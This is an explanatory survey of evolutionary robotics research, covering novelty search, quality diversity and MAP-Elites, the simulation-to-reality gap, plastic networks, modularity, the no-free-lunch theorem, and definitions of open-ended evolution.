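Novelty search needs no formula for progress, but the designer still has to define when two behaviours differ. Describing a robot's behaviour by its end position builds in a good deal of knowledge about the task, because the goal is also a position. Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of description matters by changing it and, in one case, the maze.

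| Change to the hard-maze experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Position at 200 moments instead of one | No significant loss |
| Only the square reached on a 4 × 4 grid | About 117,000 trials on average |
| Only the distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs solved |
| End position as before, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs solved |

The detailed description has 400 numbers and allows vastly more behaviours, yet it did not harm the search. The grid distinguishes only 16 behaviours and made the search about three times slower, but the search still worked. Describing a robot by its distance from the goal harmed the search far more, even though distance can take many more than 16 values. A robot in the blind alley and another on the correct route may be equally far from the goal. Once the first is in the archive, the second no longer counts as new, and the search can lose that stepping stone.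 A crude description can therefore be good if it separates stepping stones from dead ends.

With the walls removed, robots could drive out of the maze onto empty ground. Each slightly different heading gave a new end position, so robots could be rewarded for novelty without learning to navigate the corridors. The distance score did no better there. It solved the maze in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different from the result of rewarding novelty. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in classification tasks, where physics does not restrict what a network can do. A network that answers yes or no to 1,000 pictures has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and almost all of them would count as new but be useless.

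### Walking on two legs

In Lehman and Stanley's other, harder experiment, a simulated robot with two legs and no torso had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible, and a fall ended the trial. Its network received only two inputs, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground. The ordinary score was the square of the distance travelled. Novelty search described the robot's behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at each second.

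Early networks all make the robot fall over. The first leg swings, which could develop into a gait, often make it fall sooner, so a distance score favours networks that topple it a long way forward. Sims's falling towers also scored well by toppling, but they were exploiting the score, because evolution could lengthen the falls by making the bodies taller. This robot's body was fixed, so even a mediocre walk would outscore the best fall.

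Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, while the best from runs scored on distance covered 2.88 metres. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance score. About 80% of novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on a gait that took fewer than four steps.

The comparison is slightly uneven because novelty search used a record of the whole walk, while the distance score used only where it ended. Lehman and Stanley argue, reasonably, that adding this information to the score would have favoured a particular style of walking, but some of novelty search's advantage may come from the richer record. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for the distance score, so a single novelty run could easily do worse than a run using the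 distance score.

### Attempts to repeat the result

According to Lehman and Stanley, a 2009 study by Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result with a different evolutionary algorithm. Rewarding novelty alone produced solutions fastest, and combining it with the distance score produced more exact ones. This fits a weakness Lehman and Stanley acknowledge, that novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one.

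Two student projects at Swarthmore College had less success on other tasks. Riley (2015), in *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, simulated a simple walker with joints only at the hip. The score was the horizontal distance moved by a point on its body, so even a fall raised the score. The ordinary score produced average best results between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the height of the point, while novelty search reached 0.191. With the point halfway up the body, a fall alone scored about 0.14, so the novelty walkers had hardly learned to walk. But novelty search used populations of 10, compared with 100 for the ordinary score. Over the 15 generations of each run, that gave it 150 trials against 1,500, and far fewer than in the original experiments. Riley also suspected that the task was not very deceptive, which the ordinary score's results support.

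The other project, Evers and Rubayo's *Competition Between Objective and Novelty Search on a Deceptive Task*, gave both methods the same population of 100 for 30 generations. Its agent visited ten targets to regain energy, but was also rewarded for time in a safe zone away from them. Over 30 runs, the best scores averaged 0.613 with the ordinary score and 0.603 with novelty, not a significant difference. Novelty search peaked earlier, in generation 11.7 on average instead of 17.4, and Evers and Rubayo conclude that it is more efficient. But an early peak can also mean that a search stopped improving early. Measuring how long each method took to reach the same score would have been a better test. Evers and Rubayo also described behaviour by the three terms of the score itself, which may have hidden stepping stones as the distance from the goal did in the maze.

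These projects are too small to overturn the original results, but they are a reason not to expect novelty search to win whenever a task looks deceptive. Lehman and Stanley also caution against reading their paper as proof that novelty search is the better method. Researchers still use it where scores are rare or misleading. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) applies it to several related tasks at once, so that a discovery in one can help in another, and reports additional benefits on problems with deceptive objectives.

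### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search rewards a clumsy new gait as much as an excellent one. Quality diversity also uses the performance score, but only to compare networks that behave alike. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines the task as dividing all possible behaviours into niches and finding the best performer in each. A slow crawler then competes only with other crawlers. Pareto selection also keeps several kinds of network, but only those with the best trade-offs between chosen aims. Quality diversity keeps the best crawler even if a galloping robot beats it on every aim.

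*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail the best-known algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a score and a few dimensions that describe behaviour, then divides each dimension into intervals to make a grid. The program scores some random genomes and puts each into the cell that matches its behaviour. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the genome there, and tests the copy. The program puts the copy in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring genome, which the copy replaces.

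For example, the score for a two-legged robot could be its speed, and the description could be the share of time each foot touches the ground. Dividing the range of each share into thirds gives nine cells. Seven tests might go as follows.

| Genome | Origin | Left foot | Right foot | Speed (cm/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 80% | 85% | 5 | Fills high/high |
| B | Random | 75% | 90% | 8 | Replaces A |
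| C | Random | 20% | 70% | 3 | Fills low/high |
| D | Copy of C | 45% | 60% | 12 | Fills medium/medium |
| E | Copy of D | 70% | 75% | 15 | Replaces B |
| F | Copy of E | 50% | 55% | 10 | Loses to D |
| G | Copy of D | 50% | 30% | 2 | Fills medium/low |

The grid then contains four robots.

| | Left foot low | Left foot medium | Left foot high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right foot high | C, 3 | Empty | E, 15 |
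| Right foot medium | Empty | D, 12 | Empty |
| Right foot low | Empty | G, 2 | Empty |

The grid still holds G, the slowest of the seven robots, but not F, which was five times as fast. The fastest robot, E, descends from C. A program that kept only the best genome after the first three tests would have kept B and deleted C. Researchers often measure such a grid by the number of filled cells, here four, and by the sum of the scores in them, here 32. Some cells may never be filled because no possible robot behaves that way.

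Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern. The grid had 512 × 512 cells, arranged by a network's total connection cost and by how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than ordinary evolution, random sampling and an earlier quality diversity method, and it also found the best single network. Mouret and Clune think ordinary evolution did worse because the task is deceptive. When they traced the ancestors of four networks, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, as E's did on a small scale. They called these results preliminary and said they would redo the experiments.

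### A six-legged robot that loses a leg

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes the best-known use of MAP-Elites, which was to prepare a walking robot with six legs and 18 motors for damage that nobody had specified. Each genome was a list of 36 numbers that set the rhythm and range of the joints, rather than a neural network.

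The score was an intact robot's walking speed in a simulator, and the description was the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, roughly 13,000 cells contained a gait.

When the real robot slows down, it uses the grid as a list of predictions. It tries a promising gait, measures the speed and corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After a single trial, and ignoring measurement error, the correction is

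new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − expected speed)

where s is 1 for the gait just tested and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. Suppose the first gait should reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.10 because a leg is missing. A similar gait with s = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.12. A very different gait with a prediction of 0.22 keeps it and becomes the better choice. The robot stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best prediction for any gait. If the different gait reaches 0.21 and no prediction is above 0.22, the search is over, since 90% of 0.22 is 0.198. The actual method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain.

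The team compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Chosen gait (m/s) | Standard gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

These are medians of 40 tests per condition, using eight separately evolved grids. In the four cases with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The same kind of trial-and-error search did not find working gaits when the team ran it directly on the 36 numbers, without the grid. Results were much the same when the team picked six descriptors at random from 63 candidates, though all the candidates came from people who knew how legged robots move.

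### Descriptions that nobody writes by hand

In most quality diversity work, a person chooses the dimensions of the grid. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) still describes them as "set by expert users". *Quality Diversity* explains why the choice is difficult. A description of behaviour is aligned with the score if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. End positions in a maze are aligned with reaching the exit, but the number of legs a creature has isn't aligned with walking well. People often want variety of the second kind, which does little to guide the search. One solution in *Quality Diversity* is to use two descriptions in the same run, one to drive the search and one to produce the variety people want.

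*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) cites attempts since 2020 to automate the choice, most of which train a second network to summarise the states that a simulated body passes through. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) also learns descriptions without a designer defining them. *AutoQD* derives its descriptions from everything a network does during its trials. At each moment, the program lists the state of the simulated body and the network's action. It passes this list, z, through many random wave functions of the form cos(w·z + b) and averages the results over the trial. Networks that act alike in the same situations get similar averages. A standard statistical method then finds the few directions in which the networks differ most, giving more weight to high scorers. These directions become the axes of the grid, and the program recalculates them as the collection grows.

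Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with hand-made descriptions on six simulated bodies, with three runs each. They sorted both collections into the hand-made grid and added up the scores. AutoQD had the higher total on all six bodies, and about twice the other method's total on a four-legged one, even though the other method had searched that same grid. On two other measures of variety, AutoQD lost to a competing method on two of the bodies. On HalfCheetah, a running body, it had collected many gaits that slid slowly forward with tiny joint movements. These gaits differed from each other, but few people would have wanted them. On the other body, a two-legged walker, AutoQD's axes emphasized the feet too much and missed gaits that lifted the whole leg.

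A language model can also write the description. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) gave GPT-4o a task in plain words, such as grasping a mug. GPT-4o wrote a test of success, three possible scores, four quantities to measure and four moments to measure them. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives 16 descriptions, each with its own grid. After a short run with each score, the program kept the score that had produced the most successes. The candidates were again simple arm movements, defined by a starting pose and a direction, rather than networks.

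The table gives the average number of distinct successful behaviours over five runs, counted in a grid that the researchers had designed.

| Task | GPT-4o, 16 descriptions | GPT-4o, one description | Hand-written description | Ordinary genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 376 | 141 | 6 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 334 | 97 | 113 | 0.6 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Push a mug | 141 | 138 | 110 | 9 |

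The hand-written description for grasping was the gripper's position when it first touched the mug. This position distinguishes useful grasps from each other but gives no guidance while most movements miss the mug. Garrabé and colleagues expect the hand-written description to catch up in runs longer than 50 generations. They did not test several hand-written descriptions together, so much of the gain may come from using 16 grids rather than from the language model. When each method used only one description, the language model's did far better on grasping and slightly worse on the drawer.

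### General skill or a library of specialists

Cully's robot copes with injuries that its designers never simulated because it has a large library of specialized gaits and an effective method of choosing from it. The robot can recover from the loss of a leg because some of the 13,000 gaits hardly used that leg to begin with, and a short series of trials is enough to find one. If no stored gait suited the damage, the search would not find a good one.

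Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested the value of such a library by changing the ground friction and the mass of a simulated walker. They took the score of the best network in each collection under each condition and added up these scores over the whole range. For friction, AutoQD's collection scored 1,430, three others scored between 1,204 and 1,309, and the collection based on hand-made descriptions scored 30. So a varied collection doesn't guarantee a network that copes with change, since it may vary in ways that don't help. The researchers also picked the best network after seeing the results, whereas a working robot would have to try several to find it.

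A single network can acquire a skill that carries over to a new maze. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune took 50 networks that novelty search had evolved to solve the hard maze and put them in one more than twice as wide, where a robot repeating its old path would soon hit a wall. Without further evolution, the networks explored significantly more of the new maze than random networks did, including random networks with the same number of units. Velez and Clune then set 14 goals and let evolution continue. For ten of those goals, evolution reached a solution significantly faster when it started from the transferred networks than from random ones.

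Velez and Clune also transferred 50 networks that had solved the hard maze under the distance score, which took 306 runs to produce. These explored the new maze about equally well, so novelty search was not responsible for the skill. Any network that solves the hard maze by reading its sensors seems to have learned something about corridors, and novelty search seems mainly to make such networks easier to obtain.

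The specialists in a library may also have more in common than their behaviour suggests. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argued that the best genomes from different cells probably lie close together in a small part of all possible genomes, and aimed to use this to fill a grid with fewer trials. Garrabé and colleagues note that other researchers have trained a single controller to reproduce a whole library, so that it performs different skills on verbal instruction. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) starts with one model that has already learned, without rewards, to generate many controllers. Evolution then searches the model's inputs for varied and high-scoring behaviours instead of changing each controller's weights.

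## Why evolved networks tend to be good at one narrow thing

A single evolved network rarely handles much beyond the tests used to select it, which is partly why engineers keep libraries of specialized networks. A network can be narrow in the task it performs, the conditions it works in or the method it uses.

A network that balances the pole in CartPole is narrow in its task because its score rewards no other skill. Networks can also be narrow in the conditions they tolerate. In 1994, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff at the University of Sussex evolved networks to steer a robot towards a white triangle rather than a white square. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, reports that these networks succeeded about 80% of the time in suitable lighting and failed if someone opened the blinds during the day. The robot also relied on a shortcut. Floreano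 and Urzelai explain that it told the shapes apart by comparing two light receptors at well-chosen points in its field of view. Even in good lighting, this method would not distinguish a new pair of shapes that looked alike at those two points.

### The argument from selection

The usual explanation is that selection keeps only what raises the score, so other abilities decay and may even be a disadvantage. The tests are also few, so they share accidental features, such as the same lighting, and the simplest network with a high score relies on those features. If all of this is true, evolution will tend to produce a network that does one task, in one setting, by a shortcut.

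The opening claim is too strong. Skills that are not part of the formula can still raise the score, as returning to the charger did in the battery experiment. Features that make no difference to the score can also survive by chance, because selection reliably removes only those that lower it.

Mutation tends to destroy abilities that the fitness function doesn't score. Suppose a lineage has a 2% chance per generation of losing such an ability. After 80 generations, about 20% of lineages would still have it, since 0.98⁸⁰ is about 0.2. The loss will be faster if the ability shares weights with the scored task, because changes that improve performance on the task may damage the ability. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* describes a similar loss in language models. However, an unused ability directly lowers fitness only if the fitness function penalizes the units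 and connections that produce it.

The battery robots lost less of their old skill than this argument might suggest. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano took the population from generation 240 and moved the light to each of the other three corners in turn, leaving the charger where it was. Evolution took at most 20 more generations to produce a robot as good as the previous best. Floreano continued each run to 80 generations, then returned the light to its original corner for one of the three populations. Its scores hardly fell, although selection had not rewarded the old skill during those generations.

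The skill survived in the population, but that doesn't mean any single network could handle both light positions. The average score did not rise over 30 more generations, and Floreano suspected that the population had lost much of the variety it needed to keep adapting.

A broader objection comes from biology, where old traits often acquire new uses. Some dinosaurs had feathers long before any of their descendants flew, probably for warmth or display. Selection for one ability may likewise produce others as by-products. The networks that Velez and Clune moved to a larger maze, for example, could explore corridors they had never been scored in. But selection maintained feathers for their uses at the time, not for future flight. Unscored abilities can therefore exist, but this gives an engineer no reason to expect a particular one.

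### From simulation to a real robot

The easiest way to test the claims about accidental features is to evolve a controller in simulation and then load it onto a real robot. Performance often drops, a loss known as the reality gap. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones.

For *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulation of a Khepera robot from measurements of the real robot's sensors and motors. They evolved networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, with three levels of random noise in the simulation. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. They scored each network out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The table gives the average scores.

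| Noise in the simulation | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best results in every column, but the researchers assigned the marks by their own judgement, and the marks for individual runs overlapped. For example, one lamp-seeking network evolved without noise got 8 for its match, while two evolved with realistic noise got 6.

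A network evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. It failed on the real robot, which never turned by quite the same angle twice, so the robot drifted off this circuit and hit objects on the side where its network was blind.

The other network had evolved with double noise and depended on it. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were too dimly lit to drive the wheels together. In the simulation, random noise often pushed both readings high enough to move the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into a wall. The network scored 7 for quality in simulation and 2 for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation.

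These cases support the claim that networks come to rely on accidental features, but the simplicity of their methods did not cause the failures. A simple method can be robust, and Jakobi notes that controllers that constantly correct their own errors tolerate inaccurate simulations better. A shortcut is most likely to cause trouble when it relies on a feature that is dependable in the tests but not in use.

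Engineers can also narrow the gap by mixing tests in simulation with tests on the real robot. The review *Evolutionary robotics* points out that this can also help when the robot is damaged, because a broken part makes the robot differ from its simulation just as a modelling error does.

### Varying what the robot should ignore

In a later paper, Jakobi explained why adding noise had not always helped. The extra noise was present in every trial, so networks could evolve to depend on it. Jakobi therefore recommended varying the simulation, including the amount of noise, from trial to trial.

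Suppose one network relies on a feature of the simulation and scores 1 when the feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent. A second network ignores the feature and always scores 0.8. If the feature is present in every trial, selection favours the first network. If it is present in only half of them, the first network averages 0.6 and selection favours the second.

To apply this, the designer lists the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task needs, and models them roughly. The designer then varies these interactions slightly between trials, which favours networks that tolerate errors in the model, and varies everything else in the simulation so much that no network can score reliably by using it.

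Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot that had to drive up the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a light on one side and then turn to that side at the junction. The simulation used only two straight corridors. When the robot had gone far enough along one, the program moved it to the middle of the other, facing the wall. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high, low or random in different trials. It also varied the corridors' length and width (13 to 23 cm), the robot's starting angle and the response of its wheels and sensors.

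Each network's score was its average over ten trials. A run took about four hours on a computer, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then tested one evolved network 60 times in a real maze, and it succeeded every time. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The same method also improved on the robot that had failed when the blinds were open. The 1994 networks failed completely when researchers hung flashing lamps above the arena. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, Jakobi's simulation gave pixels a value of 14 or 15 if they pointed at a shape and anything from 0 to 13 if they pointed at a wall. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could have any value, so networks had no reason to use them. Networks evolved this way found the triangle reliably under the flashing lamps, though they still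 did only one task.

Floreano and Urzelai object that adding noise or extra environments requires the designer to know in advance what will make a solution fail. Jakobi also warns that if there is too much variation, no reliable network will evolve.

### Networks that change during a trial

Floreano and Urzelai's alternative was to let a network adjust itself to surroundings that nobody had foreseen. They tested it on the task in which a Khepera has to switch on a lamp and then stay under it. In the adaptive networks, the genome stores no weights. It gives each unit a sign, one of four learning rules and a learning rate η. The weights start each trial at small random values and change ten times a second:

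w ← w + ηΔw

The simplest rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active. It sets Δw = (1 − w)xy, where w is the connection's current weight and x and y are the outputs of the two units. The weight changes by Δw multiplied by the learning rate, η. If w = 0.5, x = 0.8, y = 0.5 and η = 0.5, Δw is 0.2 and the weight rises by 0.1 to 0.6. The other three rules can also weaken a connection, for example when only one of the two units is active.

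Floreano and Urzelai then loaded evolved networks onto a Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and infrared sensors with a different range. The table gives the average score of one network of each kind on each robot, over ten tests.

| Robot | Weights change during the trial | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Khepera | 0.499 | 0.302 |
| Koala | 0.322 | 0.071 |

On the Khepera, the fixed network drove the robot in loops that fit the arena's dimensions and passed the switch and the lamp. On the Koala, it drove the robot in spirals with no visible attraction to either, and some fixed networks got stuck against the walls. The adaptive network drove both robots toward the switch, then toward the lamp once it was lit.

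In Floreano and Urzelai's results, the adaptive networks' average score fell by 35% in the move from the Khepera to the Koala, compared with 76% for fixed weights, though they write that the move did not affect the adaptive networks' performance. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the Koala had a different arena and a different position-measuring system. Comparing the two types of network on the same robot is more reliable. The adaptive network scored 1.7 times as much as the fixed one on the Khepera and 4.5 times as much on the Koala, but ten tests of a single network are weak evidence for a general rule.

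Random changes to the weights did not produce the same benefit. When Floreano and Urzelai added noise to fixed weights during the trial, the best networks scored only 0.1 to 0.2. But the researchers avoided describing the adaptive networks as learning, because they had no evidence that the networks stored new knowledge. The rules may just have kept readjusting the weights to whatever the robot was doing.

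*Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) extends this approach to walking robots with many joints, using Hebbian learning rules to control them. Its networks worked on a physical robot without further training and handled conditions that were absent from their training in simulation. The researchers had not varied the terrain, friction, mass distribution or damage during training, so the learning rules provided some of the robustness that Jakobi's method gets from varied trials.

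### Goals that share sub-problems

Varied trials and learning rules widen the conditions in which a network can do its task. To make networks better at taking on new tasks, Kashtan and Alon in 2005 evolved logic circuits and small pattern-recognition networks while repeatedly switching the goal between different combinations of the same sub-problems.

One of their tasks uses the eight-pixel images on which Mouret and Clune later tested MAP-Elites, where certain patterns in each half count as an object. Under one goal, the network must output 1 only if there is an object on both sides, and under the other, if there is an object on either side. Suppose one group of units detects objects on the left and another detects them on the right, each with an output of 0 or 1. A final threshold unit with two weights of 1 can combine them. With a bias of −1.5, it outputs 1 only if both detectors do, and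 with a bias of −0.5, it outputs 1 if either does. Changing the bias is therefore enough to switch the network between goals, whereas a network that mixes the two halves together might need many changes.

Networks evolved under switching goals became modular, with densely connected groups of units and few connections between the groups, and they adapted quickly to each new goal. Networks evolved under a constant goal were less modular and adapted more slowly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) followed this up in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. But Ellefsen and colleagues note that the effect depends on how often the goal changes and does not appear in some types of network. It is also unclear how to design a suitable series of goals for most practical tasks.

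Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks on the same eight-pixel task without changing the goal. They added a second aim, to keep connections few and short, but it affected selection only 25% of the time. They measured modularity by Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. In the standard version for undirected networks, two triangles joined by one connection have a Q of about 0.36.

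| Typical result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues started with networks that already performed perfectly on the old goal, so neither method began with more accurate networks. Using a random number as the second aim did not have the same effect.

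Penalising connections made the networks in the pixel task less narrow, even though it discourages wiring that the current task doesn't need. Removing the unnecessary connections separated the two detectors and made them easier to reuse. In the food-and-poison networks of Ellefsen and colleagues, a similar penalty also helped networks learn new associations faster and forget fewer old ones. But the new goal in the pixel task needed exactly the same detectors as the old one, so that result doesn't show that a modular network would adapt quickly to an unrelated task.

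Another form of modularity repeats one small network throughout a controller. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of such designs, cites studies in which these controllers adapted better to changes in a robot's body, and transferred better to new bodies, than controllers built as a single piece. One explanation is that a repeated module has to work in many positions, so a shortcut that helps in only one of them is less useful.

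### The "no free lunch" theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search methods that never test the same genome twice. Any two such methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of genomes, with each way counted equally. This theorem can look like a proof that narrowness is unavoidable.

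For example, there are eight ways to assign scores of 0 or 1 to three genomes. Whatever order a method tests the genomes in, it finds its first 1 on the first test in four assignments, on the second test in two and on the third in one. The remaining assignment has no 1. No rule for choosing the next genome can do better on average across all eight assignments.

The theorem compares search methods, though, and implies little about how many things the resulting network can do. A single scoring function can reward a network for its average performance on a hundred tasks. Most of the functions the theorem averages over also have no useful pattern, so one genome's score gives no clue to the scores of similar genomes. In real tasks, a small change to a good controller often leaves it fairly good, and a robot that can avoid walls in one corridor is more likely to avoid them in another.

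Wolpert also proved related results about learning, which concern how well a network will do on cases it has not seen. The pixel task has 256 possible images, so there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to label them yes or no. If all these labellings were equally likely, knowing the right answer for 255 images would not help predict the last one. But "an object on both sides" is a far more regular rule than most of those labellings, and a network can exploit that regularity. The theorems apply equally to gradient descent and evolution, so they cannot explain why one would produce broader networks than the other.

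### One score or narrow tests

A single score can produce a network with broad abilities, and language models are the strongest example. In the main phase of their training, gradient descent lowers one number, the average of −ln p over a huge collection of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The penalty, −ln p, is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The formula has no term for translation, arithmetic or programming, yet models acquire some ability in all three.

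Language models can do tasks such as translation and arithmetic because their training text contains examples of them. A model that can translate is better at predicting the next word of a translation, and one that can calculate is better at predicting the end of a calculation. The single prediction score therefore depends on a very wide range of abilities.

Language models show that optimising only one number does not by itself make a network narrow. They don't show that evolution would produce the same breadth, since gradient descent gets far more guidance from each example and the text supplies the right answer at every step. Language models are also far larger than the controllers in these experiments, and most receive further training with other scores before people use them.

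Evidence from evolved networks suggests that narrowness comes more from the tests than from the score. In the T-shaped maze of Pinville and colleagues, networks tested in changing situations generalised far more often than networks tested in only one, although both were scored the same way. Jakobi's robots also became reliable in new conditions because their trials varied, without a term for reliability in the fitness function.

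Narrow tests seem to be the main reason evolved networks work only in narrow conditions or rely on shortcuts, but a network's ability to take on a new task also depends on what the score rewards. Clune and colleagues tested every network on all 256 possible images, yet networks selected only for accuracy still adapted slowly to a new goal. Networks also selected for a second aim adapted much faster.

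Network size limits evolution less than it used to. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which can train networks with billions of weights. For large networks and populations, it processes training data more than a hundred times faster than earlier evolution strategies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because the score combines a model's answer to a direct question with its answer to a question about its own knowledge. Ordinary gradient training treats the two as separate inputs and cannot calculate a slope across them. An evolutionary score can combine results from any number of separate tests, so broad scoring is possible in principle if the engineer can run enough trials.

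Nelson and colleagues concluded in their survey that nobody had yet shown how to evolve complex controllers "in the general case or for generalized tasks". Researchers at the time typically studied tasks such as finding a light source. Controllers from 2025 and 2026 handle more difficult bodies and surroundings, but most still have one job, such as walking, jumping gaps in Minecraft or getting through a maze. The walking robots with Hebbian rules cope with a wider range of conditions, which is progress on one part of the problem. The language models that Qiu and colleagues tuned with evolution strategies can do many things, but they had gained that breadth through gradient descent before evolution began.

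## What "open-ended" means

A network can have very broad abilities without being open-ended, because breadth describes what one network can do at one moment, while open-endedness describes a process that keeps producing results, such as a long run of evolution. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of each without the other. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, but it could only play Go. A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text can do many things, but someone who had fully modelled that text would find nothing new in its output. Hughes and colleagues allow that a model might be open-ended if it recombined ideas and checked the results against some outside measure.

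A long list of tasks does not make a system open-ended either. AdA, another DeepMind system, practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, yet its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A process can also run forever and only repeat itself. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes the aim of the field as systems that keep generating new behaviours "without cycling through a set of predefined ones". Removing the fitness function may leave only genetic drift. In research on human creativity, an open-ended task is instead one with more than one right answer, as Soros, Adams and colleagues explain in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024).

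The term comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes, mostly in computers. Researchers in the field still disagree about its meaning. Some of the definitions that Soros and colleagues collected require that a system never settle at an optimum, and others require that its complexity be able to increase indefinitely. They found no agreed measure of open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) distinguishes definitions based on variety from those based on complexity, without trying to settle the disagreement.

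### Continued evolutionary activity

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, wanted a test that would work on both simulations and fossils. The researcher first chooses which components to count, such as genomes or biological families. Each component has a counter, a, that rises by one for every time step it exists, on the assumption that useful components last longer. Three statistics describe the system at any time:

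D = number of components present

A_mean = (a₁ + a₂ + …) / D

A_new = (sum of the counters between a lower and an upper limit) / D

If three families have existed for 10, 4 and 1 time steps, D is 3 and A_mean is 5. With limits of 3 and 5, only the second family counts as a new success, and A_new is 4/3, or about 1.3.

Components can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death but picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. Activity counts as adaptive only if it exceeds the shadow's. The researchers found three classes of long-term behaviour.

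| Class | Diversity D | A_new | A_mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Many researchers have used class 3 as a test for open-ended evolution. "Unbounded" and "positive" have exact meanings here. A quantity f is unbounded if

lim (t → ∞) of [highest value of f up to time t] / t > 0

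and positive if

lim (t → ∞) of [average value of f up to time t] > 0

So the record value must keep growing at least in proportion to time. This is stricter than the everyday meaning. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would eventually pass any number, but it would still count as bounded under this test.

Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. Echo was in class 1 or 2 whatever the settings. Two collections of fossil data, one with 7,111 families and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals, were in class 3. The fossil data had no neutral shadow, because the researchers took a family's appearance in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. They also acknowledged that more recent fossils are easier to find, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

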